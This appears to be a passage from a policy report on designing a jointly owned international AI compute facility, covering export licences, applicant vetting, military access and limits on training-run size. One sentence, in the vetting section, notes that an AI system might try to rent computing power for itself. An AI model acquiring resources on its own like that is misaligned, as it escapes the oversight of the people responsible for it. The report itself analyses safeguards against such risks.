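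Hosts do not always keep such promises. The United States agreed in 1947 to let people reach the United Nations in New York, but in 1988 it refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. A headquarters agreement with the host also does not stop another country from restricting what its companies supply. The International Criminal Court has such an agreement with the Netherlands, but in 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, and American companies could no longer freely serve him.

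A treaty could bind the supplier by exempting the facility from American chip controls. China and the other members would have to accept whatever inspections Washington demanded in exchange, and two-thirds of the US Senate would have to consent. Those votes would be hard to find, because the treaty would give China regular access to some of America's best chips. In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar called America's best chips "simply not for sale" to China and welcomed the November rule.

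BIS could grant the same exemption by regulation, without the Senate, as it did for recommender systems. That would be much quicker, but a later administration could withdraw it just as quickly. The members would probably also have to persuade the White House, because BIS might not be free to decide. In its press release, BIS (2026) attributed the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that this was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS had not written.

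A standing licence looks more achievable. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created one for data centres in certain countries. Once BIS has approved a data centre, American companies can ship chips to it without a new licence for each order. The host government has to assure the US government that the technology will be safe, and the operator may have to disclose its customers, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). BIS did not design the scheme for a facility with China as a member, so it would have to write special terms, including a stated number of chips for Chinese users.

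There is reason to think BIS might agree, because under the November rule it will consider applications case by case. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) adopted the same policy for some direct sales to China. The policy covers chips below 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H100. If the US government will consider allowing sales of such chips to buyers who would keep them in China, it has a weak case for refusing to let Chinese scientists use them in a facility where inspectors are present.

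The main drawback would be a loss of independence. Lawyers at Hughes Hubbard & Reed observed that, under an expanded version of the scheme, data centre companies would in effect volunteer for American jurisdiction abroad in exchange for chips. The conditions could also be detailed. For example, the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026 required some approved companies to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. The Diffusion Rule had created that category of company, however, so the condition may have disappeared with the rule.

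In a pool, disclosure would also be uneven. The US government would learn what Chinese and Brazilian applicants were doing, while the Chinese and Brazilian governments would learn nothing about American applicants. The members could correct this by giving every member government the same customer list, but applicants would then have to accept that more governments knew about their projects.

Buying chips from several suppliers would make it harder for one state to close the facility. But AMD and Google, the obvious alternatives to Nvidia, are also American, and Chinese chips may still be subject to American law. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate its rules, because their makers had probably relied on American technology. Engineers would also have to adapt programs to each kind of chip, as PARAM's buyers did in the 1990s. If the facility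 reserved Huawei chips for Chinese users and Nvidia chips for everyone else, it would have two pools of chips, and the members would find it harder to show that they treated all applicants alike.

If the chips were split among four unlinked sites in different states, with 2,500 at each, every site would have its own threshold of 760. Chinese companies could then use about 3,000 chips in total without a licence, or 30 percent of the pool. One host might also accept an applicant that another had barred. However, the arrangement would require four sets of buildings and inspectors and negotiations with four host governments, and it could not run any job that needs more than 2,500 chips. BIS would also notice the split. It could treat the sites as linked if they shared a queue or moved work between them, and could change the definition if they did not.

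A standing licence combined with a headquarters agreement is probably the best the founders could get. They should settle the licence before they order any chips, while the supplier still wants the sale and no member has paid for machines it may be unable to use. The agreement should also specify what happens if the US government withdraws the licence, such as a refund for members who lose access. Without that clause, a Chinese member could pay for 2,500 chips and later learn that its companies may use only 760.

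## Vetting applicants

American law requires the screening office to count the chips that Chinese companies use, so the office has to know which of its customers are Chinese companies. It uses a know-your-customer check to establish who an applicant is, who owns and funds it, and what it wants the chips for. Banks have done such checks for decades, and most of their methods work here too. The harder questions are political, such as whether an applicant's nationality should count against them and how far to trust a member state that vouches for its own people.

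### What to check, and in what order

The order matters because staff use each answer to decide where to look next. For example, they can't trace a company's owners until they know exactly which company it is.

| Check | What settles it | How it commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | an extract that the office itself gets from the company register, plus a tax number | staff accept the applicant's own copy, or match a transliterated name to the wrong organisation |
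| 2. Legal form | the certificate of incorporation or founding statute | a "research institute" is really a department of a ministry |
| 3. Owners and ultimate parent | the share register, ownership filings and group accounts | the search stops at the first holding company |
| 4. Funders | grant letters, loan agreements and investment contracts | staff count shares and overlook a loan that carries a veto |
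| 5. Named users | passports, employers' letters and publication records | a whole laboratory shares one account |
| 6. Purpose | a plan that names the data, the model and the chip-hours | the description would fit almost any project |
| 7. Past conduct | sanctions and export lists, court records, the facility's own logs | a company looks clean because its founders set it up last month |
| 8. Sponsor state | a signed statement from a named ministry | the ministry signs without looking |
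| 9. Changes | the applicant's duty to report them, and repeated searches | nobody looks again after admission |

Even the identity check has become harder. Egan and Heim, in a proposal for cloud companies, noted that an AI system might try to rent computing power for itself, so a provider should make sure every account belongs to a legitimate legal entity. Software can also now fake a face on a video call, so members' embassies could check directors' passports in person.

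Checking ownership usually takes the most time. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, someone who holds at least 25 percent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. Five investors with 20 percent each would fall below that percentage, even if one ministry directed them all. The office should therefore add up the shares of investors who act together, and ask who can veto decisions or appoint directors.

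Public registers are of limited help in checking who owns an applicant. The United States planned to start collecting ownership information in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to European ownership registers. The office would have to demand ownership records from applicants and ask the state of registration to confirm them.

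Lists of barred companies are quick to search but easy to rely on too much. Silicon Graphics checked one before it shipped computers to a Russian weapons laboratory in 1996, and the laboratory wasn't on it. Today the problem is often unlisted subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, then suspended the change in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects this extension with the truce between the United States and China. If the suspension then ends, a subsidiary that passed the office's check in December could face restrictions in January without having changed. The office has to repeat its searches when the lists or the applicants change.

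### From banks to cloud companies

American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce this duty for more than a decade and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but it also made customers more evasive. The rule covered transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some people split their money between accounts or days. Congress has since made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Preventing financial crime is also expensive, and financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274 billion on it in 2022.

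When Egan and Heim wrote, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their AI chips. They wanted the US government to require checks on any customer whose total computation reached roughly the level of GPT-4's training. Providers would not have to read customers' code to measure this, since they bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours to FLOP. They would verify the company, its directors, its owners and its general purpose, and report high-risk customers to the government. Signs of risk would include unclear funding, managers with posts at research institutions in a country of concern, and large flows of data to or from such a country.

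An applicant to the imaginary facility would need all 10,000 chips for 58 days to reach that threshold, so the office might go a year without vetting anyone. Egan and Heim knew that smaller models could also be dangerous and left those to other safeguards. A pooled facility would have to be one of those safeguards, so it should verify every applicant and keep the longer investigation for large or hazardous projects.

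The office would be better placed than a cloud company to notice structuring. Cloud companies see only their own customers, and antitrust law may limit what they can tell each other. A shared facility receives all requests in one queue, so staff can compare owners, users and code suppliers across applications. They would still not see what compute an applicant rents elsewhere.

The US Commerce Department took up part of the idea in January 2024. It proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models which could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to make the same identity checks. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind the reporting of AI training. The identity checks kept their legal basis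 because they rested on an earlier order, which Trump had signed in 2021.

### What American law asked for in 2025 and 2026

The government then used export controls to cover many of the same customers. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that supplying chips for AI training may require a licence if the supplier has "knowledge" that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another embargoed country. Suppliers may not "self-blind" by avoiding questions so as not to learn the answers. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List for training such models, even if the company has broken no rule.

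BIS refers companies to lists of warning signs. Its general list has long included a buyer who is reluctant to explain the end use, a buyer with little business background, and a product that does not suit the buyer's line of work. A small accounting firm asking an AI facility for 2,000 chips would be an example of the last sign.

The November 2026 rule's duty to investigate who owns a data centre's customers applies even without suspicion, and BIS's summary of the duty gives no minimum shareholding. The summary does not withdraw the 2025 warning, so the office should plan to satisfy both the rule and the warning.

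Data centres in China can have a similar duty. When BIS relaxed its policy on some chip sales to China in January 2026, it required the recipient to run "rigorous" customer checks to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register text. A Chinese operator that bought chips on those terms would already be doing much of what the office would ask.

The most detailed American vetting questions may no longer be law. They were in BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, which the AI Diffusion Rule added to the validated end user (VEU) scheme for approving foreign data centres. The November rule amends the part of the regulations that contained the guidelines, so it probably removed them, although Morrison Foerster describes it as removing only "most" of the Diffusion Rule. The approval scheme itself is older and should survive.

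The guidelines were for vetting operators, but the office could ask applicants many of the same questions. A data centre company and its parents and subsidiaries had to be free of ties to restricted military and intelligence users, and a joint research agreement counted as a tie. The company had to report shareholdings and loans from China and other embargoed countries. If its shares traded mainly on a stock exchange in certain allied countries, it could leave out stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. But it had to add together the stakes held by different agencies of one government. It also had to keep its records for five years.

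The pool could not copy other parts of the guidelines. It would fail their ownership test because China would own a share of it. The guidelines would also deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, which would rule out many of the people China might send to the screening office.

### Open calls and personal vetting

Public supercomputers already use a simpler way to vet applicants. The EU's EuroHPC JU selects them mainly by where their organisation is located and whether the project merits computing time. *Access to EuroHPC Systems* applies the same location test to universities, public authorities and companies. For the older machines, EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories, including Israel, Tunisia and Ukraine. The test doesn't consider a scientist's nationality, so an Iranian scientist at a Finnish university passes it. Access is free,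 but in return users acknowledge the machine in their publications, help publicise the results and submit a final report.

The organisation's "AI Factories" (supercomputers and support services for AI work) offer three sizes of access. The table converts the hours to the imaginary facility's chips, though EuroHPC's processors (GPUs) differ in speed.

| Access mode | GPU-hours | When EuroHPC assesses requests | Time on all 10,000 chips |
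|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | up to 5,000 | continuously | half an hour |
| Fast Lane | up to 50,000 | continuously | 5 hours |
| Large Scale | more than 50,000 | after two cut-off dates a month | more than 5 hours |

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme investigates individuals. Many foreign students and researchers who need a visa must get a certificate from the Foreign Office before they begin postgraduate work in sensitive subjects, including some computing. Applicants describe their planned research, education, jobs, publications and funding, and name referees. A certificate covers one project at one institution, so anyone who changes projects needs a new certificate.

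Under official guidance, applicants should allow at least 30 working days, or longer in the busy summer months. The Foreign Office refused about 1,100 people in 2022, up from 13 in 2016. Part of the rise came from extending the scheme to cover conventional military technology, and researchers as well as students. The figures cannot show how many of the 1,100 were dangerous, because nobody learns what a refused applicant would have done.

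Neither system would be enough on its own. EuroHPC's reviewers could approve an excellent project without noticing that one of its users also works for a missile laboratory. The British scheme would probably reveal that link, but it depends on visas, and most of the pool's users would log in from abroad. Checking everyone would also be slow. If 3,000 people used the facility each year and each check took one working day, the office would need about 14 staff for the checks alone.

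A sensible compromise is to match the depth of the check to the request. For a Playground-sized job, staff could verify the organisation and search the lists for its users' names. They would investigate each user if the project needed more than 50,000 chip-hours, or if a project of any size involved a hazardous subject. The subject has to count because even 5,000 chip-hours is about 7 x 10^21 FLOP, twice as much as the agriculture ministry's fine-tuning job and far more than it takes to remove a model's safeguards.

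### Passports

An applicant's nationality is quick to check and sometimes points to a real risk, but it does not identify everyone who might pass on secrets. A government can threaten a scientist's relatives at home, and China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to assist the country's intelligence services. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of a European uranium enrichment company, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to produce fuel for nuclear weapons. A ban on Pakistani staff would have stopped him. Theodore Hall, who gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb in 1944, was an American physicist at Los Alamos, so a ban on foreign staff would not have excluded him.

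Nearly everyone a nationality ban excludes is harmless, and some are refugees from the government the office is worried about. Britain can decide alone which nationalities to exempt from its scheme, and it exempts citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries. In a pool, China would have to vote for a rule against Chinese citizens. It would surely ask for one against Americans in return, and the facility would lose many of the scientists its members built it for.

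The American chip threshold depends on where companies have their headquarters, so it does not require the office to consider applicants' citizenship. A Brazilian who works for a company headquartered in Beijing counts towards the 760 chips, but a Chinese citizen at a Brazilian university should not. If the supplier state attached nationality bans to its licence, as it did with supercomputers, the office would have to enforce them, but it should record them as the supplier's conditions and keep them out of its own criteria.

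For its own purposes, the office would learn more by asking about a user's ties than about nationality, which is only weak evidence of them. Staff could ask who employs the user now, whether a second institution pays them, and whether they must report on their research to a state agency or work for a government later in return for a scholarship. Staff can ask Americans and Chinese the same questions, and a refugee can answer them honestly and pass. Asking them would not have caught Hall, who offered secrets out of conviction.

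### A member state's word

Member states could also vouch for applicants, much as governments nominate candidates for the International Atomic Energy Agency's training fellowships. A sponsor state can read its own company register, tax records and criminal records, which foreign staff often cannot. It could also lose its share of the facility if it vouches for a fraudulent applicant. A sponsorship rule singles out no country, so every member can vote for it.

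The sponsor may itself be cheating. The Russian laboratory that bought American computers in 1996 belonged to the state. If Russia had been a member of a pool, a ministry could have signed a letter confirming that the laboratory would only model water pollution. A sponsor can also do harm by refusing to sign for, say, a university that has criticised the government or a small company that competes with a state-owned one. A scientist in exile may have no sponsor at all.

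The office should therefore treat a sponsor's letter as evidence about facts the sponsor can know, such as who owns a company, but make its own decision. If the applicant belongs to the sponsor state, a second member or an independent inspector should confirm the important facts. People without a sponsor could apply through the country where they work, or directly to the review board. The members could also agree to cut part of a state's computing time if it knowingly certifies something false. The penalty should not cover honest mistakes, or cautious ministries would stop sponsoring applicants they don't know.

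### One application

Suppose a company spun out of a Brazilian university wants to predict crop failures from satellite images. It asks for 300 chips for 30 days, which is 216,000 chip-hours or about 3 x 10^23 FLOP. Its application lists nine users in Brazil, four in China and one in Germany, which is not a member of the pool.

Brazil's company register confirms the company's identity and legal form. The university owns 40 percent, three founders own 10 percent each, and an investment fund belonging to a Chinese province owns 30 percent. Since no shareholder has a majority, the company probably does not count as Chinese under the November rule.

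The investment contract changes the picture. The fund has also lent the company money, and it may convert the loan into 50 new shares for every 100 that exist now. It would then hold

(30 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 53 percent,

and the company's ultimate parent would be in China. All 300 chips would count towards the American limit. If other Chinese companies were already using 500, the total would be 800, and the facility would need a licence.

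One of the four users in China gives a university address, but his recent papers also name an institute that designs naval radar. The office withholds his account until it has applied its rules on defence users. The German user is a professor, and her university can confirm that it employs her. She mentions that five students will share her login, but each student needs a separate account and check.

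The stated purpose is believable, and the computing estimate fits it. But a model that recognises crops from orbit could be trained to recognise vehicles, so staff check the labels in the training data, which are crops, soil and cloud. The company is too new to have a record, so staff look up the founders' earlier jobs and check how the university used its last allocation. Brazil sponsors the application. China confirms who controls the fund, but the office relies on the investment contract to establish the fund's rights, because China has an interest in the answer.

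The office can admit the company without the radar researcher. It requires 30 days' notice before the fund converts its loan, and reserves the right to cut the job to the room left under the American limit, which would be about 250 chips here. If the fund converted the loan without telling anyone, the company would have broken its contract, but the facility would be without a licence. The office therefore asks Brazil, as sponsor, to report any new share issue on the day the company registers it.

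## Military and security-agency users

The screening office kept a radar researcher out of the Brazilian crop project under rules on defence users that the members have yet to write. Those rules could turn on who the user is, who pays, what the work is for, or whether the results will be public. The choice matters a great deal to applicants such as these:

- a defence ministry that wants to run weather forecasts
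- a civilian university with a defence ministry's grant to train robots that can walk over rubble
- a security agency that wants to test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks

### Four places to draw the line

| The rule looks at | Ministry's weather forecasts | University with a defence grant | Agency testing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| the user | refuse | admit | refuse |
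| the funder | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| the purpose | admit, if the forecasts serve civilians | admit, if the robots are for rescue work | admit, if the agency only wants to prevent harm |
| openness of results | admit, if the ministry publishes them | admit, if the university publishes | refuse, unless the agency publishes what it finds |

A ban on defence ministries, armed forces and security agencies is the easiest rule to apply, because the office already establishes every applicant's legal form. But the result depends on how a government arranges its departments. Britain's national weather service, the Met Office, belonged to the Ministry of Defence until 2011. A ban would have excluded it until then and admitted it afterwards, although it did the same forecasting. Britain placed its AI Security Institute, which tests models for danger, in its science ministry, while another country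 might give that job to an intelligence agency. The ban would also admit a university without anyone checking whether its grant contract is for military work.

A rule against military funding would stop the university and much harmless research, because armed forces pay for a lot of ordinary science. In 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, awarded Moderna up to $25 million for work on messenger RNA, the technology the company later used in its Covid vaccine. Governments could also avoid the rule by moving a grant from the defence budget to the science budget. The office can learn more from the contract than from the funder's name. The project is probably military if the ministry can block publication or expects the university to deliver working software to an army laboratory. A military grant that lets the university publish whatever it finds is weak evidence that the project is military.

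Purpose is closest to what the members care about, but it is hard to check. A forecast of wind and cloud is the same calculation for fishing boats as for bombers, and Eisenhower postponed the Normandy landings by a day because of a weather forecast. The office could at least check which region the ministry wants to forecast and in how much detail. The ministry would need to explain a request for hourly winds over a neighbour's airfields. The security agency poses a different problem, because its testers can only learn whether a model can break into a network by having it try, and a successful attempt gives them a method of attack.

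If the office requires applicants to publish their results, it doesn't have to judge their motives. The ministry's reasons for wanting a forecast hardly matter if everyone can read it at the same time. But the agency would have to publish its method of attack or not use the facility, so the rule works badly for the applicant whose work might do the most for safety. Companies would also object, since many need to keep their results confidential for commercial reasons.

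### What CERN and the EU decided

Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them "generally available", according to the British treaty series text from Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1960). Excluding military work was easier for CERN's founders because they limited its programme to fundamental research on high-energy particles and closely related work, which gave armed forces little reason to seek access. A facility that can run almost any program on 10,000 chips will be far more useful to them.

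Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, also restricted projects by purpose, requiring them to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) changed that requirement when it took effect on 23 December 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU expands strategic technology funding to include defence sector*.

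Citing Russia's war against Ukraine, the European Parliament and Council of the EU made a "targeted exception" to Horizon Europe's civil focus for the programme's Accelerator, which finances young companies. The Accelerator's ordinary support may now include "potential dual-use applications" (those with both civil and military uses), as long as the project also advances civilian use. A branch of the scheme that buys shares in growing companies may also fund "innovation in critical defence technologies". EUbusiness reported that by June 2026 the EU had launched a €100 million call for growing defence companies.

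In the law's preamble, the lawmakers also wrote that AI gigafactories should become "key infrastructure" for rapidly expanding "the power of AI in defence technologies". The preamble is explanatory and does not grant anyone access, but the binding articles add support for dual-use projects to the aims of the Digital Europe Programme, which helps to pay for the gigafactories.

The EU admitted more military work but restricted who can take part in it. Only companies established in the EU, in Ukraine, or in countries such as Norway that belong to both the European Economic Area and Horizon Europe can receive funding for critical defence technologies. A company controlled by any other country can take part only if the state where it is established approves guarantees that the funding will not harm the EU's security. For dual-use work, officials may restrict a call for proposals to member states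 and selected partner countries. In the Digital Europe Programme, they can similarly restrict the use of whatever a call funds, which could include computing time, but only where strictly necessary.

The EU made defence work acceptable by excluding possible adversaries. A pool that includes the United States and China could not do the same, because possible adversaries would be among its founding members.

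EuroHPC's rules have loosened as well. Its 2021 regulation (EUR-Lex) required use of the supercomputers to "focus on civilian applications", but the EU could still demand direct access when it considered this "essential for its security and defence". In its slides, ENCCS (2021), Sweden's supercomputing competence centre, described the rule for paying commercial users more strictly, as "exclusively for civilian applications".

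The corresponding article in the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), in force since January 2026, omits the phrase about civilian applications. The exception for security and defence remains. EuroHPC's governing board must also write separate rules for using the EU's share of gigafactory time on projects "related to security". When EuroHPC JU (2026) announced the amendment, it described the gigafactories' users as researchers, startups and industrial partners, and did not mention defence.

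An applicant in December 2026 therefore faces one set of rules from EuroHPC JU and possibly others from the computing centre. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) is open to scientists and public bodies, and reviewers score their projects on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on quality of implementation. None of those criteria would exclude a defence ministry. But computing centres may add their own restrictions, according to *EuroHPC Projects*, a page published by the Italian centre Cineca.

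One centre has kept a strict ban. *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026) forbids users of a EuroHPC machine in Sofia to work on "weapons, military systems, or dual-use applications intended for military end-use". Commercial customers must certify that their use is civilian. Non-commercial users must publish their results, and nobody may apply a project's results to military purposes without written permission. The publication requirement weakens the permission requirement, because any army can read published research, such as a university's work on a walking robot.

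### Should militaries have access?

Taxpayers in one member state will not want to pay for another's weapons. Separate accounts could partly resolve this objection. In the EU's gigafactories, each state's computing time will be proportional to what it pays, so its defence ministry could use only time that its own government had bought. But members would still share a building, a staff and an American licence, so a Chinese missile project could cause every member to lose its supply of chips.

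Admitting the American and Chinese militaries on equal terms would be very hard. The United States would almost certainly refuse to license Chinese military users, and China would not accept a facility that served the American military but not its own. Excluding both militaries is probably the only rule the two governments could apply equally.

Rivals also have to trust the checks. A military would want to hide its code from foreign staff, and any exemption could conceal a forbidden training run. However, rivals have sometimes tolerated each other's soldiers when they could see what they were doing. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which the United States and the Soviet Union both signed, bans military bases and weapons tests but lets armed forces support scientific research, and it allows each side to inspect the other's stations. The comparison is limited because an inspector can recognise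 a missile launcher much more easily than a program that helps to design one.

Supporters of admission worry that militaries refused by the pool might build their own computers, as India did after American officials held up its Cray. Under the draft treaty they would have to declare any group of more than 16 chips, but inspectors would probably find a military base the hardest place to enter. This is a good argument for admitting the armed forces of smaller members, which may have no other large machine, but it is less convincing for the United States or China. Neither would bring its weapons secrets to a building where the other's staff work, so they would use the pool for weather forecasting and keep their weapons programmes on their own computers.

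A military can also apply through a university or a company, or claim a civilian purpose as the Russian weapons laboratory did in 1996. If the office bans military work outright, people doing it have a reason to lie, and staff then know less about what is running. EU lawmakers had a related complaint that their own divided system might leave companies with dual-use technology unsure what support they could get.

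Still, violations of a ban are easier to prove. If staff find an army contract behind a supposedly civilian project, they can expel the applicant for the false statement without showing that the program would help build a weapon. But they have to look for the contract, because a certificate like the one commercial customers sign in Sofia would not have stopped the Russian laboratory.

In a pool that includes both the United States and China, the case for excluding military work and secret military accounts is stronger, mainly because of the American licence. Such an exclusion would still allow some narrower arrangements.

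### A separate partition

The members could set aside part of the facility for military users, with its own storage and network. EuroHPC's founding regulation already allows partitions for industry. Some civilian users want isolation too. Interface's *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026) draws on ten interviews in Poland, including one with a defence startup and one with a space startup. Three of the ten wanted isolation that would withstand an outside security audit. Cyfronet, which will host one of Poland's AI factories, told Interface that it gives each customer separate storage and prevents customers from reaching one another's computing environments.

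Isolation of this kind protects a user's secrets from other users, but it does not tell the office what the user is doing. Even a small partition could do a lot of training out of sight. With 500 of the facility's chips, it would run at

500 x 10^15 x 0.4 = 2 x 10^17 FLOP per second,

and could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in less than eight months.

The office would therefore have to verify the size and purpose of runs inside the partition, as it does elsewhere. It would also have to confirm that no cable, shared disk or administrator's account connects the partition to the other 9,500 chips, and check any model that users want to take out. A military that accepted these checks could keep its work private from other applicants, but not from the office. If a military insisted on complete secrecy, the members could reasonably offer it no more than the 16 chips it could keep unsupervised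 anyway.

### National quotas under national law

Each member could instead receive a share of the chips and decide for itself who uses them. EuroHPC does something similar when it gives the computing time that does not belong to the EU to the states that host or help fund a machine. In Poland, EuroHPC and the government each pay for half of an AI factory and each receive half of its capacity.

If ten members had equal quotas, each would control 1,000 chips. In a year those chips could perform about 1.3 x 10^25 FLOP, nearly two-thirds of the compute used to train GPT-4. A government could also approve its own weapons project, which is the sort of work the facility is meant to exclude. The members would therefore have to apply the run ceiling and the ban on weapons-relevant training to every quota. National law would settle questions such as whether a defence ministry may use its government's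 quota to forecast the weather.

The office would then check that each state stays within its quota and that states do not pool their quotas for a single large run. It would also compare each national approval with the program that actually runs. The American limit on chips for Chinese companies would still apply.

### Defensive uses only

The members could also admit security agencies for defensive work, such as testing whether AI models are dangerous or protecting hospitals from cyberattack. EuroHPC's founding regulation is a limited precedent, since it counted some dual-use cybersecurity among its civilian applications.

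An agency may find a software weakness and keep it secret for its own use. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before it warned the company. After the agency's tool leaked in 2017, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

The office would have to check both the tests and what happens to the findings. It could require the agency to name the models and abilities it will test, to use only hosted models, and to leave the full records in the facility. Staff from a second member state would watch the tests. The agency would have a deadline for reporting any flaw to the people who can fix it, and would have to give every member a summary without the working method. Tests that involve pathogens would go to the review board.

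Some agencies would reject these terms and do their testing at home. The members should accept that loss, because an agency that will not share its warnings offers them little in return for the risk.

On similar terms, the defence ministry could run its forecasts if every member received them at the same time, and the university could train its robots if its contract allowed it to publish. The radar researcher could have his account once his institute confirmed in writing that it was not involved in the crop project and had no claim on the model.

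## Setting a ceiling on the size of a run

Once the office knows who an applicant is, it compares the size of the proposed job with the run ceiling, the most FLOP that one training run may use. Staff can estimate the size with simple arithmetic before the run starts. Choosing the ceiling is harder. Laws and proposals since 2023 set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. On the imaginary facility's chips, a run at the lowest threshold would take four minutes and a run at the highest would take most of a year.

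### Estimating a run before it starts

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips do about two operations with every parameter (another word for a weight), one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For most large language models, therefore:

training FLOP = 6 x parameters x training tokens.

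Take a model with 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, the text of several hundred novels, needs

6 x (7 x 10^10) x 10^8 = 4.2 x 10^19 FLOP.

Training it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens needs

6 x (7 x 10^10) x (1.5 x 10^13) = 6.3 x 10^24 FLOP.

The whole facility could do the fine-tuning in about ten seconds, but the full training would take 18 days.

An applicant can get the inputs to a compute estimate wrong, by mistake or on purpose. A token counts each time the model trains on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion in all. Some models also use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.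 Counting 37 billion parameters gives 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP, close to the published estimate, while counting all 671 billion gives 6 x 10^25.

The office can check the answer against the hardware request by converting the requested chip-hours into FLOP. The European Commission lets developers use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent, but a screening office should ask for both. If the applicant with the 70-billion-parameter model wants 3,000 chips, the job should last about 61 days, so a request for 120 days would leave about half the time unexplained.

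| Size of run (FLOP) | Time on all 10,000 chips, 16-bit numbers | Time if 8-bit numbers double the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 42 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 10^24 | 2.9 days | 1.4 days |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 14 days |
| 10^26 | 290 days | 145 days |

The last column matters because an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The real gain is usually smaller, since some steps still need the longer numbers. But if the office set a limit in chip-hours and assumed 16-bit arithmetic, a run of up to twice the intended size could pass.

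The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the bit length of the numbers. Scher and colleagues would count either the raw operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Under both rules, an applicant who switches to 8-bit numbers reaches the ceiling sooner and gains no extra allowance. The switch doesn't affect the American chip limit, because total processing performance (TPP) multiplies speed by bit length, so the higher speed and shorter bit length cancel out.

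### Lines in law and in proposals

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a government would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, with all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve it in writing. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, as would using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train a model that predates the treaty. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the 10^24 limit slightly below the training run of DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025, to leave a margin for better methods.

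The EU's AI Act allows training runs above 10^25 operations, but it presumes that the resulting models pose "systemic risk", and their developers have to test them, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The European Commission also sets a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. Above it, the Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose, and the developer has lighter duties such as documentation.

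Companies that modify someone else's model take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 2.1 x 10^24 FLOP, 21 times what the draft treaty would allow. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold that exempts most fine-tuning. It would suit a shared facility badly, because three companies in succession could each add just under a third and together nearly double the computation used to train a model without any of them exceeding the threshold.

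President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. California used the same threshold in SB 53, a 2025 law that makes developers of models trained above that threshold publish safety information and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act also uses it. Proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals for 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25. Some proposals would let only a joint international laboratory work above the threshold.

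| Line (FLOP) | Source | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | draft treaty | inspectors must approve the run |
| 10^23 | draft treaty | ban on further training of older models |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | documentation duties for general-purpose models |
| 10^24 | draft treaty | ban on all training, apart from authorised exceptions |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | testing, incident reports, security |
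| 10^26 | California and New York | published safety information, incident reports |

The largest training runs have already exceeded all of these thresholds. The largest run of publicly known size, Grok 4's, used about 5 x 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The facility would need four years to repeat it. Epoch AI also finds that frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, the largest runs of 2030 could use some 3,000 times as much computation as today's, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

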